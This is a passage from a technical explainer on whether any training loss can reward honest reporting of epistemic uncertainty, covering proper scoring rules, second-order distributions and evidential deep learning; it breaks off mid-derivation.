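# Can any training objective reward a model for honestly reporting its epistemic uncertainty?

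## What does it mean for a model to report epistemic uncertainty?

Many machine-learning models output probabilities. For example, a medical classifier might assign a 50% probability to a bone needing a cast, and a language model might assign 70% to its own answer being correct. Uncertainty quantification studies what such numbers mean and how far people can rely on them. Most work in the field starts by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty remains even when someone knows the true probability of each outcome. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about what the true probability is, and more knowledge could remove it.

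*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a survey that much later work builds on, compares guessing whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may well put 50% on each answer in both cases. They could resolve their uncertainty about the word by checking a dictionary, but they couldn't look up the result of the toss.

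A user who sees only "50%" from a model cannot tell these situations apart. The source of the uncertainty matters when people can postpone a decision or collect more data, as they often can. Hüllermeier and Waegeman grant that someone who has to act at once may have no use for it, an argument that Bayesians often make. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of an X-ray for which a model gives a 50% chance that the bone needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or it may be clear to a better reader while the model cannot distinguish between a diagnosis that certainly requires a cast and one that certainly does not. Improving the model helps only in the second case.

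Training adjusts a model to lower a loss, a number that depends on the model's report and the actual outcome. (A reward is a loss with the sign reversed.) So training can teach a model to report its epistemic uncertainty honestly only if some loss is lowest for the honest report. To check whether such a loss exists, we need to define precisely what the report contains and what would make it honest.

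### Three beliefs about a coin

Take one particular coin. It has some true probability of landing heads, $\theta$, which nobody observes directly; people only observe tosses. Somebody might hold any of these beliefs about it:

- **Belief A:** the coin is certainly fair, so $\theta = 1/2$.
- **Belief B:** the coin has either two heads or two tails, and both are equally likely, so $\theta$ is 1 or 0.
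- **Belief C:** every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Each belief is a *second-order distribution*, a probability distribution over possible true probabilities. The more familiar *first-order prediction* gives one probability for each outcome. Averaging a second-order distribution $Q$ produces a first-order prediction, the *mean prediction* $\bar\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}[\theta]$, which is 1/2 for all three beliefs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use A and C to point out that, after averaging, someone who has established that the coin is fair makes the same prediction as someone who has no idea about it.

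The beliefs differ in their spread. The *epistemic variance* is the variance of $\theta$ under the belief, that is, the expected squared distance between the true probability and the mean prediction. Under A it is 0. Under B the true probability always lies exactly 1/2 away from the mean, so the variance is 1/4, the largest value that any distribution between 0 and 1 can have. Under C it is

$$\int_0^1 \left(\theta - \tfrac12\right)^2 d\theta = \tfrac{1}{12}.$$

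Real systems produce second-order distributions in several ways. A Bayesian method assigns a probability to every model in some family, and each model makes its own prediction. In an ensemble, the predictions of several separately trained networks serve as a rough sample from such a distribution. Other networks output the parameters of a second-order distribution directly. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, contrast all of these with the ordinary classifier, which outputs a single probability and so behaves as if it had no epistemic uncertainty. They also consider learners that output a plain set of candidate probabilities, partly because uniform distributions such as C are ambiguous. Belief C may express either total ignorance about the coin or solid knowledge that it came from a factory that makes every bias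 equally often.

### Dividing the total

The usual way to put numbers on the two kinds of uncertainty comes from information theory. For a coin, the entropy $H(\theta) = -\theta \log_2 \theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta)$ is 1 bit at 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the standard split, in which $Y$ is the outcome of the toss:

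$$\underbrace{H(\bar\theta)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[H(\theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{I(Y;\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the expected entropy of $Y$ once $\theta$ is known. The epistemic term is the mutual information between $Y$ and $\theta$, which is how much we expect the entropy of $Y$ to fall when we learn $\theta$. Mutual information is symmetric, so the epistemic term also measures how much we expect to learn about $\theta$ from a single toss.

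Under belief A, the only candidate is $\theta = 1/2$, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Learning $\theta$ would add no information, so the whole bit is aleatoric. Under belief B, both candidates have zero entropy, because a two-headed or two-tailed coin is perfectly predictable. The expected entropy is therefore 0, so the whole bit is epistemic, and one toss would remove it by revealing $\theta$.

| Belief | Mean prediction | Epistemic variance | Total entropy (bits) | Expected entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
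|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: certainly fair | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B: two heads or two tails | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: every bias equally likely | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

Wimmer and colleagues find the rather low value for C, 0.28 bits, troubling. C is the uniform distribution, which statisticians commonly use to represent complete ignorance, yet B gets the maximum even though a person with that belief has already excluded every bias but two. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance. Mutual information also depends slightly on location. By the formula above, it is about 0.039 bits for a belief spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7 and about 0.043 bits for one spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, although the intervals are equally wide.

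Epistemic variance avoids the oddity about location, since both intervals give the same variance, but it too ranks B above C, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already listed as a deficiency. Whether that ranking is a deficiency depends on what the number is for. If it is meant to measure how far the stated 50% may be from the truth, B is the worst case, because under B the 50% is certain to be wrong by the largest possible amount.

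### Rewarding an honest probability

For first-order predictions, statisticians worked out long ago how to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that a coin will land heads with probability $p$ and reports $r$. Let $L(r,p)$ be the forecaster's expected loss. A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if $L(p,p) \le L(r,p)$ for every $p$ and $r$, so that no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. It is *strictly proper* if equality holds only at $r = p$, so that every other report has a higher expected loss.

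The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0. Its expected value is

$$L(r,p) = p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = r^2 - 2pr + p = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The Brier score is strictly proper because the forecaster controls only the term $(r-p)^2$, which is zero at $r = p$ and positive everywhere else. Someone who believes 70% and reports 90% expects to lose 0.04 on top of an unavoidable 0.21. The log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is also strictly proper, because the slope of its expected value, $-p\log r - (1-p)\log(1-r)$, is zero only at $r = p$. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review of the theory, traces the two rules to papers by Brier in 1950 and Good in 1952.

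The same inequality holds if $p$ is the actual frequency of heads rather than a forecaster's belief, so reporting $p$ still gives the lowest average loss. *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs* (2026) explains that this is why such rules are used as training losses as well as for judging forecasters.

Other ways of rewarding good predictions lack this property. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets, uses the Brier score rather than trading profit because an agent can increase its profit by betting heavily on near-certain events, regardless of how good its forecasts are.

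Rewarding only correct guesses is even worse. Suppose a forecaster gets one point for correctly predicting a coin flip. If they believe heads has a 70% chance, guessing heads earns 0.7 points on average. Heads is also the best guess if they believe the chance is 99%, so their report is the same in both cases. Asking for a probability does not help if the point depends only on which side of 50% it falls. That rule is proper but not strictly proper, since reports of 51% and 99% earn the same score.

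Now let the forecaster report $r$, and let a random device guess heads with probability $r$ on the forecaster's behalf. The expected reward is

$$rp + (1-r)(1-p) = (1-p) + r(2p-1),$$

a straight line in $r$ that rises whenever $p$ exceeds 1/2. The forecaster who believes 70% earns 0.58 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, point to this effect: even when a probability properly expresses the learner's uncertainty, a learner that minimises a loss of this kind will put everything on the likeliest outcome.

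The Brier score avoids that trap, but it does not separate the three coin beliefs. Each of them makes 1/2 the best report. If the true probability is $\theta$, the derivation above gives that report an expected loss of $(\tfrac12-\theta)^2 + \theta(1-\theta)$, and averaging over the belief gives

$$\tfrac14 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[(\theta-\tfrac12)^2\big]}_{\text{epistemic variance}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\theta(1-\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

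The quarter divides into $0 + \tfrac14$ under A, $\tfrac14 + 0$ under B and $\tfrac1{12} + \tfrac16$ under C. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives a split of this form from proper scoring rules in general, and the log loss gives the entropy version. In every case the forecaster's expected loss is the total, which is the same for A, B and C. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2023) proves a general result against using a loss that takes the whole second-order distribution as the report.

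### Two standards of honesty

The target for such a loss is clear enough when the prediction is first-order, but less clear when it is second-order. Bengs and colleagues arrange predictions in levels. At level 0, a model names an outcome, and the ground truth is the observed outcome. At level 1, it gives a probability, and the ground truth is the true probability, which nobody sees but from which every outcome is sampled. At level 2, it gives a second-order distribution, for which their table lists no ground truth.

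One answer, the *belief standard*, is that a report is honest if it equals the reporter's own belief. A forecaster who holds belief B and reports B meets this standard, even if the coin later turns out to be fair. No observation can check such a report directly. Estimating a second-order distribution in the usual statistical way would require many draws of $\theta$ for the same coin, and the coin has only one $\theta$. A true second-order distribution for this coin would put all its weight on that single value, so any report that expressed epistemic uncertainty would count as wrong. The data also don't determine what the belief should be. As Bengs and colleagues observe, a learner's epistemic uncertainty depends on its prior knowledge and on the range of hypotheses it considers, so two learners can see the same tosses, report different spreads and both be honest.

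The other answer is to judge a report over many cases together. Under what one may call the *population standard*, a report is honest if it matches the actual spread of true probabilities over the cases that the model cannot tell apart. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that outputs 50% for a coin toss, either because it has learned that the coin is fair or because it cannot distinguish coins with opposite biases. Suppose a thousand coins all look alike to the model. The variance of their true probabilities is 0 if every coin is fair, and 1/4 if half have two heads and half have two tails. Both Johnson and colleagues and Ahdritz and colleagues formalize versions of the population standard.

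Reporting epistemic uncertainty requires more than calibration, which is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A model that gives every coin in the bag a 50% chance of heads is calibrated whichever way the bag was filled, because about half the tosses land heads. In the December 2024 blog post *Calibration “resolves” epistemic uncertainty*, Jessica explains that this leaves people dissatisfied because calibrated predictions, though good enough for anyone who will act on the prediction alone, fall short of a faithful summary of the current state of knowledge.

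The two standards can require different reports. If a forecaster with belief C draws a coin from the bag of two-headed and two-tailed coins, reporting a variance of 1/12 meets the belief standard but fails the population standard, which requires 1/4. A network that has learned to output 1/4 for this bag meets the population standard, whether or not it has beliefs. The standards require the same report from a forecaster who knows the contents of the bag, because the right belief about a randomly drawn coin is then the distribution in the bag.

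The population standard has a ground truth, but it depends on the model as well as the world. If a model learns to recognize small scratches that distinguish the two-headed coins from the others, the coins it previously couldn't tell apart split into two groups. The spread within each group is zero, so an honest report must now state zero variance. The standard also requires a group of similar questions, so it is of little use for a question that resembles no other.

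### Is the distinction well defined?

Some researchers doubt that uncertainty divides so neatly. The oldest objection is that the division depends on how one describes the problem. Someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, so, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) puts it, aleatoric uncertainty has turned into epistemic uncertainty. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) describes the boundary as a decision about where to stop refining the model rather than a property of the world. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept the point and treat both kinds of uncertainty as relative to a fixed set-up.

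In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism, that the field uses "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the test data, and the entropy that would remain in a model's predictions after infinite data, and these can differ. They propose starting from a decision and its loss, defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and asking how much new data would reduce it.

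*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows how sharply definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict, using an example that is in effect belief B. Its epistemic uncertainty is maximal if we measure disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, but close to minimal if we count them. The paper also cites experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues on twelve methods, in which the estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. These correlations count against the estimators, which evidently pick up much the same thing, but are weaker evidence against the concepts.

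*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that the common measure of epistemic uncertainty, mutual information, contradicts the common definition, which is the uncertainty that more training data would remove. Suppose a coin in a locked drawer is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, and all the training data are tosses of a different, fair coin. The mutual information between the locked coin's type and the result of tossing it is 1 bit. It stays at 1 bit however many times the fair coin is tossed, but a single toss of the locked coin would reduce it to zero. Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and the way data are gathered.

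This is a serious objection to defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data removes. It does not apply to definitions based on the true probability, such as the one in *JUCAL* (2026). Under that definition, someone who knew the exact distribution of outcomes for a case would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, even if all outcomes were equally likely. Such a definition requires deciding what counts as a case. For the coin, a case is an ordinary toss of this coin, with the details of the throw left out, so the true probability and the variances of A, B and C are definite numbers.

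## Why can a score based on one outcome not reward an honest second-order report?

Suppose a forecaster reports a second-order distribution $R$ for a coin, over its probability of heads, instead of a single probability. The coin is then tossed once, and the forecaster's loss is $L(R,\mathrm{H})$ if it lands heads and $L(R,\mathrm{T})$ if it lands tails. The designer of the loss can choose these two numbers freely for every possible report.

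Let $Q$ be the forecaster's actual belief and $\bar\theta_Q$ its mean prediction. If the true probability of heads is $\theta$, the report has an expected loss of $\theta L(R,\mathrm{H}) + (1-\theta)L(R,\mathrm{T})$. The forecaster does not know $\theta$, so we average over the belief:

$$S(R,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[\theta L(R,\mathrm{H}) + (1-\theta)L(R,\mathrm{T})\big] = \bar\theta_Q\, L(R,\mathrm{H}) + (1-\bar\theta_Q)\, L(R,\mathrm{T}).$$

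The second step holds because the expression in brackets is linear in $\theta$, so its average over $Q$ depends only on the mean of $Q$, not on its spread. With more than two outcomes, the same step gives a sum over outcomes of each outcome's mean probability times its loss.

Two forecasters with the same mean prediction therefore expect the same loss from any given report, so they rank all reports in the same order. People with beliefs A (the coin is certainly fair), B (it has two heads or two tails, with equal probability) and C (every bias is equally likely) all expect a loss of $\tfrac12 L(R,\mathrm{H}) + \tfrac12 L(R,\mathrm{T})$ from a report $R$. If a loss function makes A the best report for the person who believes A, it also makes A the best report for the other two.

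### Every report with the right mean ties

Suppose now that the loss is proper, so that no report has a lower expected loss than the honest one. Take two beliefs $Q$ and $Q'$ with the same mean. Then

$$S(Q,Q) \le S(Q',Q) = S(Q',Q') \le S(Q,Q') = S(Q,Q).$$

The inequalities hold because the loss is proper, and the equalities hold because a report's expected loss depends only on the mean of the belief. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Under a proper single-outcome loss, every report with the right mean therefore has the same expected loss as the honest report. A strictly proper loss would give the honest report a lower expected loss than any other report, so no such loss exists. The honest report is free of ties only when the belief has a mean of 0 or 1, since only one second-order distribution has each of those means.

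The tie nearly always holds on each toss as well as on average. For a fixed report, the expected loss plotted against the mean of the belief is a straight line. The lowest expected loss available at each mean traces the lower edge of all these lines, which is a concave curve. An honest report's line touches this curve at the report's own mean. Where the curve is smooth, only one line touches it at each mean, so all honest reports with that mean have the same $L(R,\mathrm{H})$ and the same $L(R,\mathrm{T})$. A concave curve has at most countably many corners, and at every other mean a proper loss for second-order reports is an ordinary scoring rule for the mean prediction.

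Each of the following three scores fails to reward an honest second-order report. Let $r$ be the mean of the report, $v$ its variance, and $y$ the result of the toss, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The first score is the Brier score of the mean, $(r-y)^2$, which ignores the variance. The second adds $v$ to the Brier score as a penalty for vagueness. The third compares $v$ with the squared error $(r-y)^2$, treating $v$ as the forecaster's estimate of that error. The table gives the expected losses, and each is the same whether the forecaster holds belief A, B or C.

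| Loss | Report A | Report B | Report C |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(r-y)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| $(r-y)^2 + v$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| $(r-y)^2 + \big(v-(r-y)^2\big)^2$ | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

With the penalty for variance, all three forecasters do best by claiming to know that the coin is fair. With the squared-error check, all three do best by reporting B, even the one who is sure that the coin is fair. A prediction of 50% always misses the result of a single toss by one half, so the squared error is always 1/4. That figure includes the aleatoric uncertainty, which can't be subtracted using only one toss.

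So far $Q$ has been the forecaster's belief. The argument also covers the population standard, where $Q$ is the actual spread of true probabilities in a bag of coins that look alike to the model. The model gives the same report $R$ for every coin in the bag, so its average loss is again $S(R,Q)$. The training objective is the same for a bag of fair coins as for a bag in which half the coins have two heads and half have two tails.

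The proof assumes that the forecaster reports only once. Chambers and Lambert (2018), in *Dynamic Belief Elicitation*, show that a second report can help if the forecaster privately learns something between the two reports. In their example, two people about to take a pass-fail test each put their chance of passing at 50%. Subject A expects to learn nothing about the result from the test, while subject B expects to know afterwards whether they passed. An experimenter offers each of them either $6 for certain or the right to bet on the result after the test and win $10 if correct. Subject A takes the $6 because they would win only $5 on average from the bet, while subject B chooses the bet because they expect to win the full $10.

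The payments depend only on the subjects' choices and the final result, yet the two subjects choose differently. The experimenter learns what each subject believes about their own later probability. The method would work for the coin if the forecaster could look at both sides between the two reports. Ordinary supervised training has no such interval, because the model makes one prediction and the loss then compares it with the label.

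### The theorem of Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman

In the best-known version of this limit, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) try to prove a stronger result, that large classes of losses are not even proper. They define a second-order scoring rule as the expected loss $S(R,Q)$ above, for any number of outcomes, and carry over the definitions of proper and strictly proper.

Bengs and colleagues' characterisation theorem uses the function $G(Q) = S(Q,Q)$, the loss that an honest forecaster expects. A function of beliefs is concave if its value at a mixture of two beliefs is at least the same mixture of its values at those beliefs, and strictly concave if the value at the mixture is always greater when the beliefs differ. They prove that a loss is proper exactly when $G$ is concave and the loss of each report $Q$ gives a supertangent to $G$ at $Q$, which is a linear function that touches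 $G$ at $Q$ and is never below $G$. The loss is strictly proper only if $G$ is strictly concave.

Because only the mean matters, this theorem already rules out a strictly proper loss. An even mixture of beliefs A and B puts half its weight on a fair coin and a quarter each on a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. Its mean is 1/2, like those of A and B, so under a proper loss $G$ takes the same value at all three. A strictly concave $G$ would be larger at the mixture than at A and B. Bengs and colleagues note in an appendix that the expected loss is linear in the belief, but they prove their main result differently.

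For classification, their main theorem states that a loss cannot be proper if it meets either of two conditions:

- **Condition (i):** The loss is almost continuous in the report. For every outcome, one report has a lower loss than another exactly when its mean prediction gives that outcome a higher probability.
- **Condition (ii):** For some outcome $y$, a report $R'$ has a lower loss than a report $R$ even though its mean prediction gives $y$ a lower probability. In addition, take the amount by which a report's loss on each other outcome exceeds its loss on $y$, and add these amounts up. The total for $R'$ must be no larger than the total for $R$.

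Bengs and colleagues associate condition (i) with losses that push a learner towards sharply peaked reports. Condition (ii) is meant for losses that push it towards flat ones, for example by strongly penalising departures from the uniform second-order distribution. They acknowledge that the two conditions do not cover every loss. In the conclusion of the published paper, they also concede that the results "do not completely exclude existence", a caveat missing from their January 2023 preprint.

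### A counterexample

The Brier score of the mean prediction contradicts the theorem. A report with mean $r$ has a loss of $(1-r)^2$ if the coin lands heads and $r^2$ if it lands tails. Each loss is continuous and falls exactly when the reported probability of that outcome rises, so condition (i) holds. But for a belief with mean $m$, the expected loss is $(r-m)^2 + m(1-m)$, which is lowest for every report with $r=m$, including the honest one, so the loss is proper, though not strictly.

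The proof goes wrong in its choice of a belief. It compares an honest report of $Q$, whose mean probability of heads is $m$, with a report $Z$ that the coin certainly has two tails. To show that $Z$ does better, it needs

$$m < \left(1 + \frac{L(Z,\mathrm{H})-L(Q,\mathrm{H})}{L(Q,\mathrm{T})-L(Z,\mathrm{T})}\right)^{-1}.$$

Bengs and colleagues assume that a belief with a small enough $m$ satisfies this inequality, but the right-hand side also depends on $Q$. For the Brier score, the fraction has numerator $1-(1-m)^2 = m(2-m)$ and denominator $m^2$, so it equals $2/m - 1$ and the right-hand side is $m/2$. The proof therefore requires $m < m/2$, which is false for every positive $m$.

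Their theorem for regression, where the outcome is a number, has the same gap. The squared distance between the outcome and the predicted mean satisfies the theorem's first condition and is proper. The proof mixes two beliefs with weight $\lambda$ on one of them, and for this loss it requires $\lambda < \lambda/2$, which is impossible for a nonnegative weight.

Condition (ii) rules out a proper loss when there are only two outcomes, because its inequalities then imply that a forecaster who believes $R$ would do better to report $R'$. With three outcomes the argument fails, because the condition adds up the excess losses without weights, whereas the expected loss weights them by probability. The three-outcome Brier score of the mean prediction, which sums the squared differences over all three outcomes, is a counterexample. Suppose $R$ has mean prediction (0.5, 0.5, 0) and $R'$ has mean prediction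 (0.45, 0.275, 0.275). If the first outcome occurs, the loss is about 0.454 for $R'$ and 0.5 for $R$, even though $R'$ gave that outcome a lower probability. The excess losses on the other two outcomes add up to 0.7 for $R'$ and 1.0 for $R$. Condition (ii) therefore holds, but the loss is still proper. The second condition for regression avoids this problem because it more or less assumes that some report beats an honest one.

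The conference's page for the paper by Bengs and colleagues lists no correction. Bengs and both co-authors also contributed to a follow-up by Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024). *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* describes the earlier paper as showing that existing second-order losses are not proper, and does not mention the problem.

A loss based on one outcome still cannot be strictly proper, and proving this requires neither condition. Condition (i) makes it obvious, since a loss that meets it depends on the report only through the mean and so must score A, B and C the same. The stronger claim that such losses cannot even be proper is false. The difference matters little for training, because a loss that gives the same score to every report with the same mean as the honest one doesn't train a model to prefer the honest one. Jürgens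 and colleagues prove a version of this for classifiers that output a second-order distribution from the usual parametric family and are trained on its averaged prediction. They show that many different distributions fit equally well.

Bengs and colleagues say the difficulty arises because the loss compares a second-order report with an outcome, when it would need to compare the report with a true probability. That seems right. They add that the data for that comparison cannot exist even in principle, because the true probability for a given case is constant. This is less convincing under the belief standard, where the obstacle is that nobody observes the true probability. If somebody revealed it after the forecaster had reported, it could serve as the outcome in an ordinary strictly proper scoring rule for distributions over numbers, and a single revealed value would be enough.

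### Outcome variance and epistemic variance

Statisticians have long known of quantities that no loss can elicit directly, though there is often a workaround. Frongillo and Kash (2018), in *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties*, call a property of a probability distribution elicitable if some loss makes its true value the unique best report. Squared error elicits the mean and absolute error elicits the median, but no loss elicits the variance.

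The reason is Osband's condition that a report which is best under two distributions is also best under any mixture of them. This holds because the expected loss under the mixture is a weighted average of the two expected losses. The variance of a coin toss is $p(1-p)$ when heads has probability $p$, so it is 0 for both a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin. A loss that elicited the variance would have to make 0 the best report for both coins, and so also for an even mixture of their outcome distributions. But that mixture is the outcome distribution of a fair coin, whose variance is 1/4.

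The forecaster can instead report two averages, $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y^2]$, for an outcome $Y$. Squared error can elicit both, and the variance is then $\mathbb{E}[Y^2] - \mathbb{E}[Y]^2$. Frongillo and Kash call this indirect elicitation. The *elicitation complexity* of a property is the smallest number of reported dimensions that suffices to compute it. For the variance of a numerical outcome it is two, though one is enough for a coin coded as 0 or 1, because $Y^2 = Y$. The definition has to limit which reports count, because otherwise a forecaster could encode a whole distribution in a single real number, and every property would have complexity one.

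Frongillo and Kash point out that one can obtain any property of the outcome distribution by eliciting the entire distribution with a proper scoring rule and then calculating the property. This works for the variance of the outcome, which is awkward to elicit, but not for epistemic variance, which is not a property of the outcome distribution. Beliefs A and B give the same outcome distribution, half heads and half tails, but the epistemic variance is 0 under A and 1/4 under B. No formula can produce both values from the same distribution, however many numbers the forecaster reports. The elicitation complexity of epistemic variance is therefore undefined for a single toss.

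Two tosses of the same coin match half the time under A and always under B, so the distribution of pairs, unlike that of single tosses, contains information about the spread.

### Why more cases do not help

The spread may not show up in the data even when a training set contains many cases and the loss considers all the reports and outcomes together. Suppose a model sees $n$ coins from a factory, each tossed once. If all the coins are fair, every sequence of $n$ results has probability $2^{-n}$. If the factory instead gives each coin two heads or two tails at random, independently of the others, every sequence again has probability $2^{-n}$. The two factories therefore produce data with the same distribution. For any $n$ and any given set of reports, any loss computed from those data has the same expected value for both factories.

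Ahdritz and colleagues reach the same conclusion for their X-ray example when each scan has only one label. A second doctor's independent label for each scan would separate ambiguous scans from clear ones that the model cannot read, but a second label is impossible for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a patient recovers.

Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, quantify the loss of information when estimating the distribution of biases $\theta$ in a large collection of coins, each tossed $t$ times. The tosses carry information about only the first $t$ moments of that distribution, meaning the averages of $\theta, \theta^2, \ldots, \theta^t$. They measure error as the average distance probability must be moved to turn the estimate into the true distribution. In the worst case, every method has an expected error above $1/(4t)$, no matter how many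 coins there are.

With one toss per coin, we can learn only the average bias, and the bound is 1/4. The two factories show why a bound of this size arises. Turning the all-fair distribution into the two-sided one means moving all the probability by 1/2, so any single estimate is at least 1/4 away from at least one of the two distributions.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a general standard, which a predictor meets if no test in a chosen class can reliably distinguish real outcomes from outcomes simulated with the predictor's probabilities. A model that gives every coin a 50% chance of heads passes any test that uses one toss per coin and can't distinguish the coins, whichever factory made them. It would fail a test that could identify two-headed coins by their scratches, or one that used two tosses per coin if each coin had the same face on both sides.

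A check on single outcomes can easily appear to test the spread of a second-order distribution. For example, Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, defines a second-order model as epistemically calibrated if, among all cases that receive the same second-order distribution, the frequency of the outcome equals that distribution's mean. Hoarau shows that this is equivalent to a condition on the variance. The expected squared distance between a probability drawn from the reported distribution and the observed frequency must equal the reported variance.

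But that expected squared distance equals the reported variance plus the squared gap between the mean and the frequency, so the condition holds whenever the mean is right, whatever the variance. A model that reports B for a bag of fair coins passes. Its candidates, 0 and 1, both lie 1/2 from the observed frequency, so the expected squared distance is 1/4, which matches the reported variance even though the actual spread in the bag is 0. Hoarau proves that under this criterion the reported spread carries no information about the outcome beyond what the mean already gives. The test can still expose a model whose 50% predictions are right only on average, because coins with a high reported variance land heads 60% of the time and coins with a low one 40%.

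More cases do help if we assume something that links them. Suppose the coins come in batches of ten, and all the coins in a batch have the same bias. Tossing each coin once is then as good as tossing a single coin ten times, and a batch that gives five heads and five tails cannot consist of two-headed or two-tailed coins. An image classifier relies on a looser assumption of this kind when it treats similar images as having similar true probabilities. The conclusion about the spread depends on the assumption, which single tosses cannot confirm, because five two-headed coins and five two-tailed ones would also give five heads and five tails.

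## What do evidential losses teach a model to report instead?

Evidential deep learning trains one network to output a second-order distribution directly, using ordinary data with one label per case. Its main attraction is that it needs only one pass through one network, whereas an ensemble requires several trained networks and a Bayesian method usually requires many samples. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir named the approach in 2018, and many variants followed. No loss on single outcomes can make the honest second-order report the unique best one, so the spread that these networks report must come from something other than a reward for honesty.

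An evidential classifier usually reports a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. The network outputs one positive number per class. The proportions of these numbers give the mean prediction, and a larger sum means that the distribution clusters more tightly around it. With only two classes, as for a coin, statisticians call it a beta distribution. If the parameters are $a$ for heads and $b$ for tails, its density is proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{b-1}$, and its mean and variance are

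$$m = \frac{a}{a+b}, \qquad v = \frac{m(1-m)}{a+b+1}.$$

Beta(1, 1) is belief C, under which every bias is equally likely. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are equal. As they grow without limit, the distribution approaches belief A, that the coin is certainly fair, and as they shrink to zero, it approaches belief B, that the coin has two heads or two tails.

The parameters also work as counts. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts from Beta(1, 1) and sees $h$ heads and $t$ tails should end with Beta($1+h$, $1+t$). The original evidential network imitates this by outputting a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class and adding 1. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interprets the evidence as pseudo-counts that depend on the input. But the network has not counted any labels for that particular input, so the size of these pseudo-counts depends on the training loss.

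### Averaging a loss over the report

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) analysed the two kinds of loss that most evidential classifiers used. The simpler kind scores every candidate probability in the report $R$ against the label and averages the scores. With the Brier score, a report with mean $r$ and variance $v$ has the loss

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim R}\big[(\theta-y)^2\big] = (r-y)^2 + v.$$

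This loss is the Brier score plus a variance penalty, so the best report always has zero variance. The same penalty made all three coin forecasters claim to know that the coin was fair. After one toss that lands heads, the report with the lowest loss is that the coin is certain to have two heads. After seven heads in ten tosses, the best report is that the probability of heads is certain to be 70%. The log loss has the same effect because it is convex, so the loss at the average of several probabilities is never more than the average of their losses.

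To say what such a loss should achieve, Bengs and colleagues imagine tossing a coin $N$ times and choosing the report with the lowest total loss. They call the loss appropriate if it meets two requirements:

- **A1:** The expected uncertainty of the chosen report never increases with $N$, and at some point it falls.
- **A2:** As $N$ grows without limit, the chosen report converges to certainty about the true probability.

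Under their Theorem 1, averaging a convex first-order loss is not appropriate. With the Brier score or the log loss, A2 holds because the observed frequency of heads converges to the true probability. A1 fails because the report is already certain after one toss, so its uncertainty cannot fall further.

### Adding a penalty for certainty

The other kind of loss adds a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution $U$:

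$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim R}\big[\ell(\theta,y)\big] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(R\,\|\,U).$$

Here $\ell$ is the first-order loss, $\lambda$ is a weight the designer chooses, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. With the log loss, $\lambda = 1$ and a single toss, the report that minimises the formula is exactly the belief that Bayes' rule gives.

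The trouble starts with the second toss, because the training loss charges the penalty again for every example. Suppose a fraction $\hat p$ of the tosses landed heads. The average loss is then

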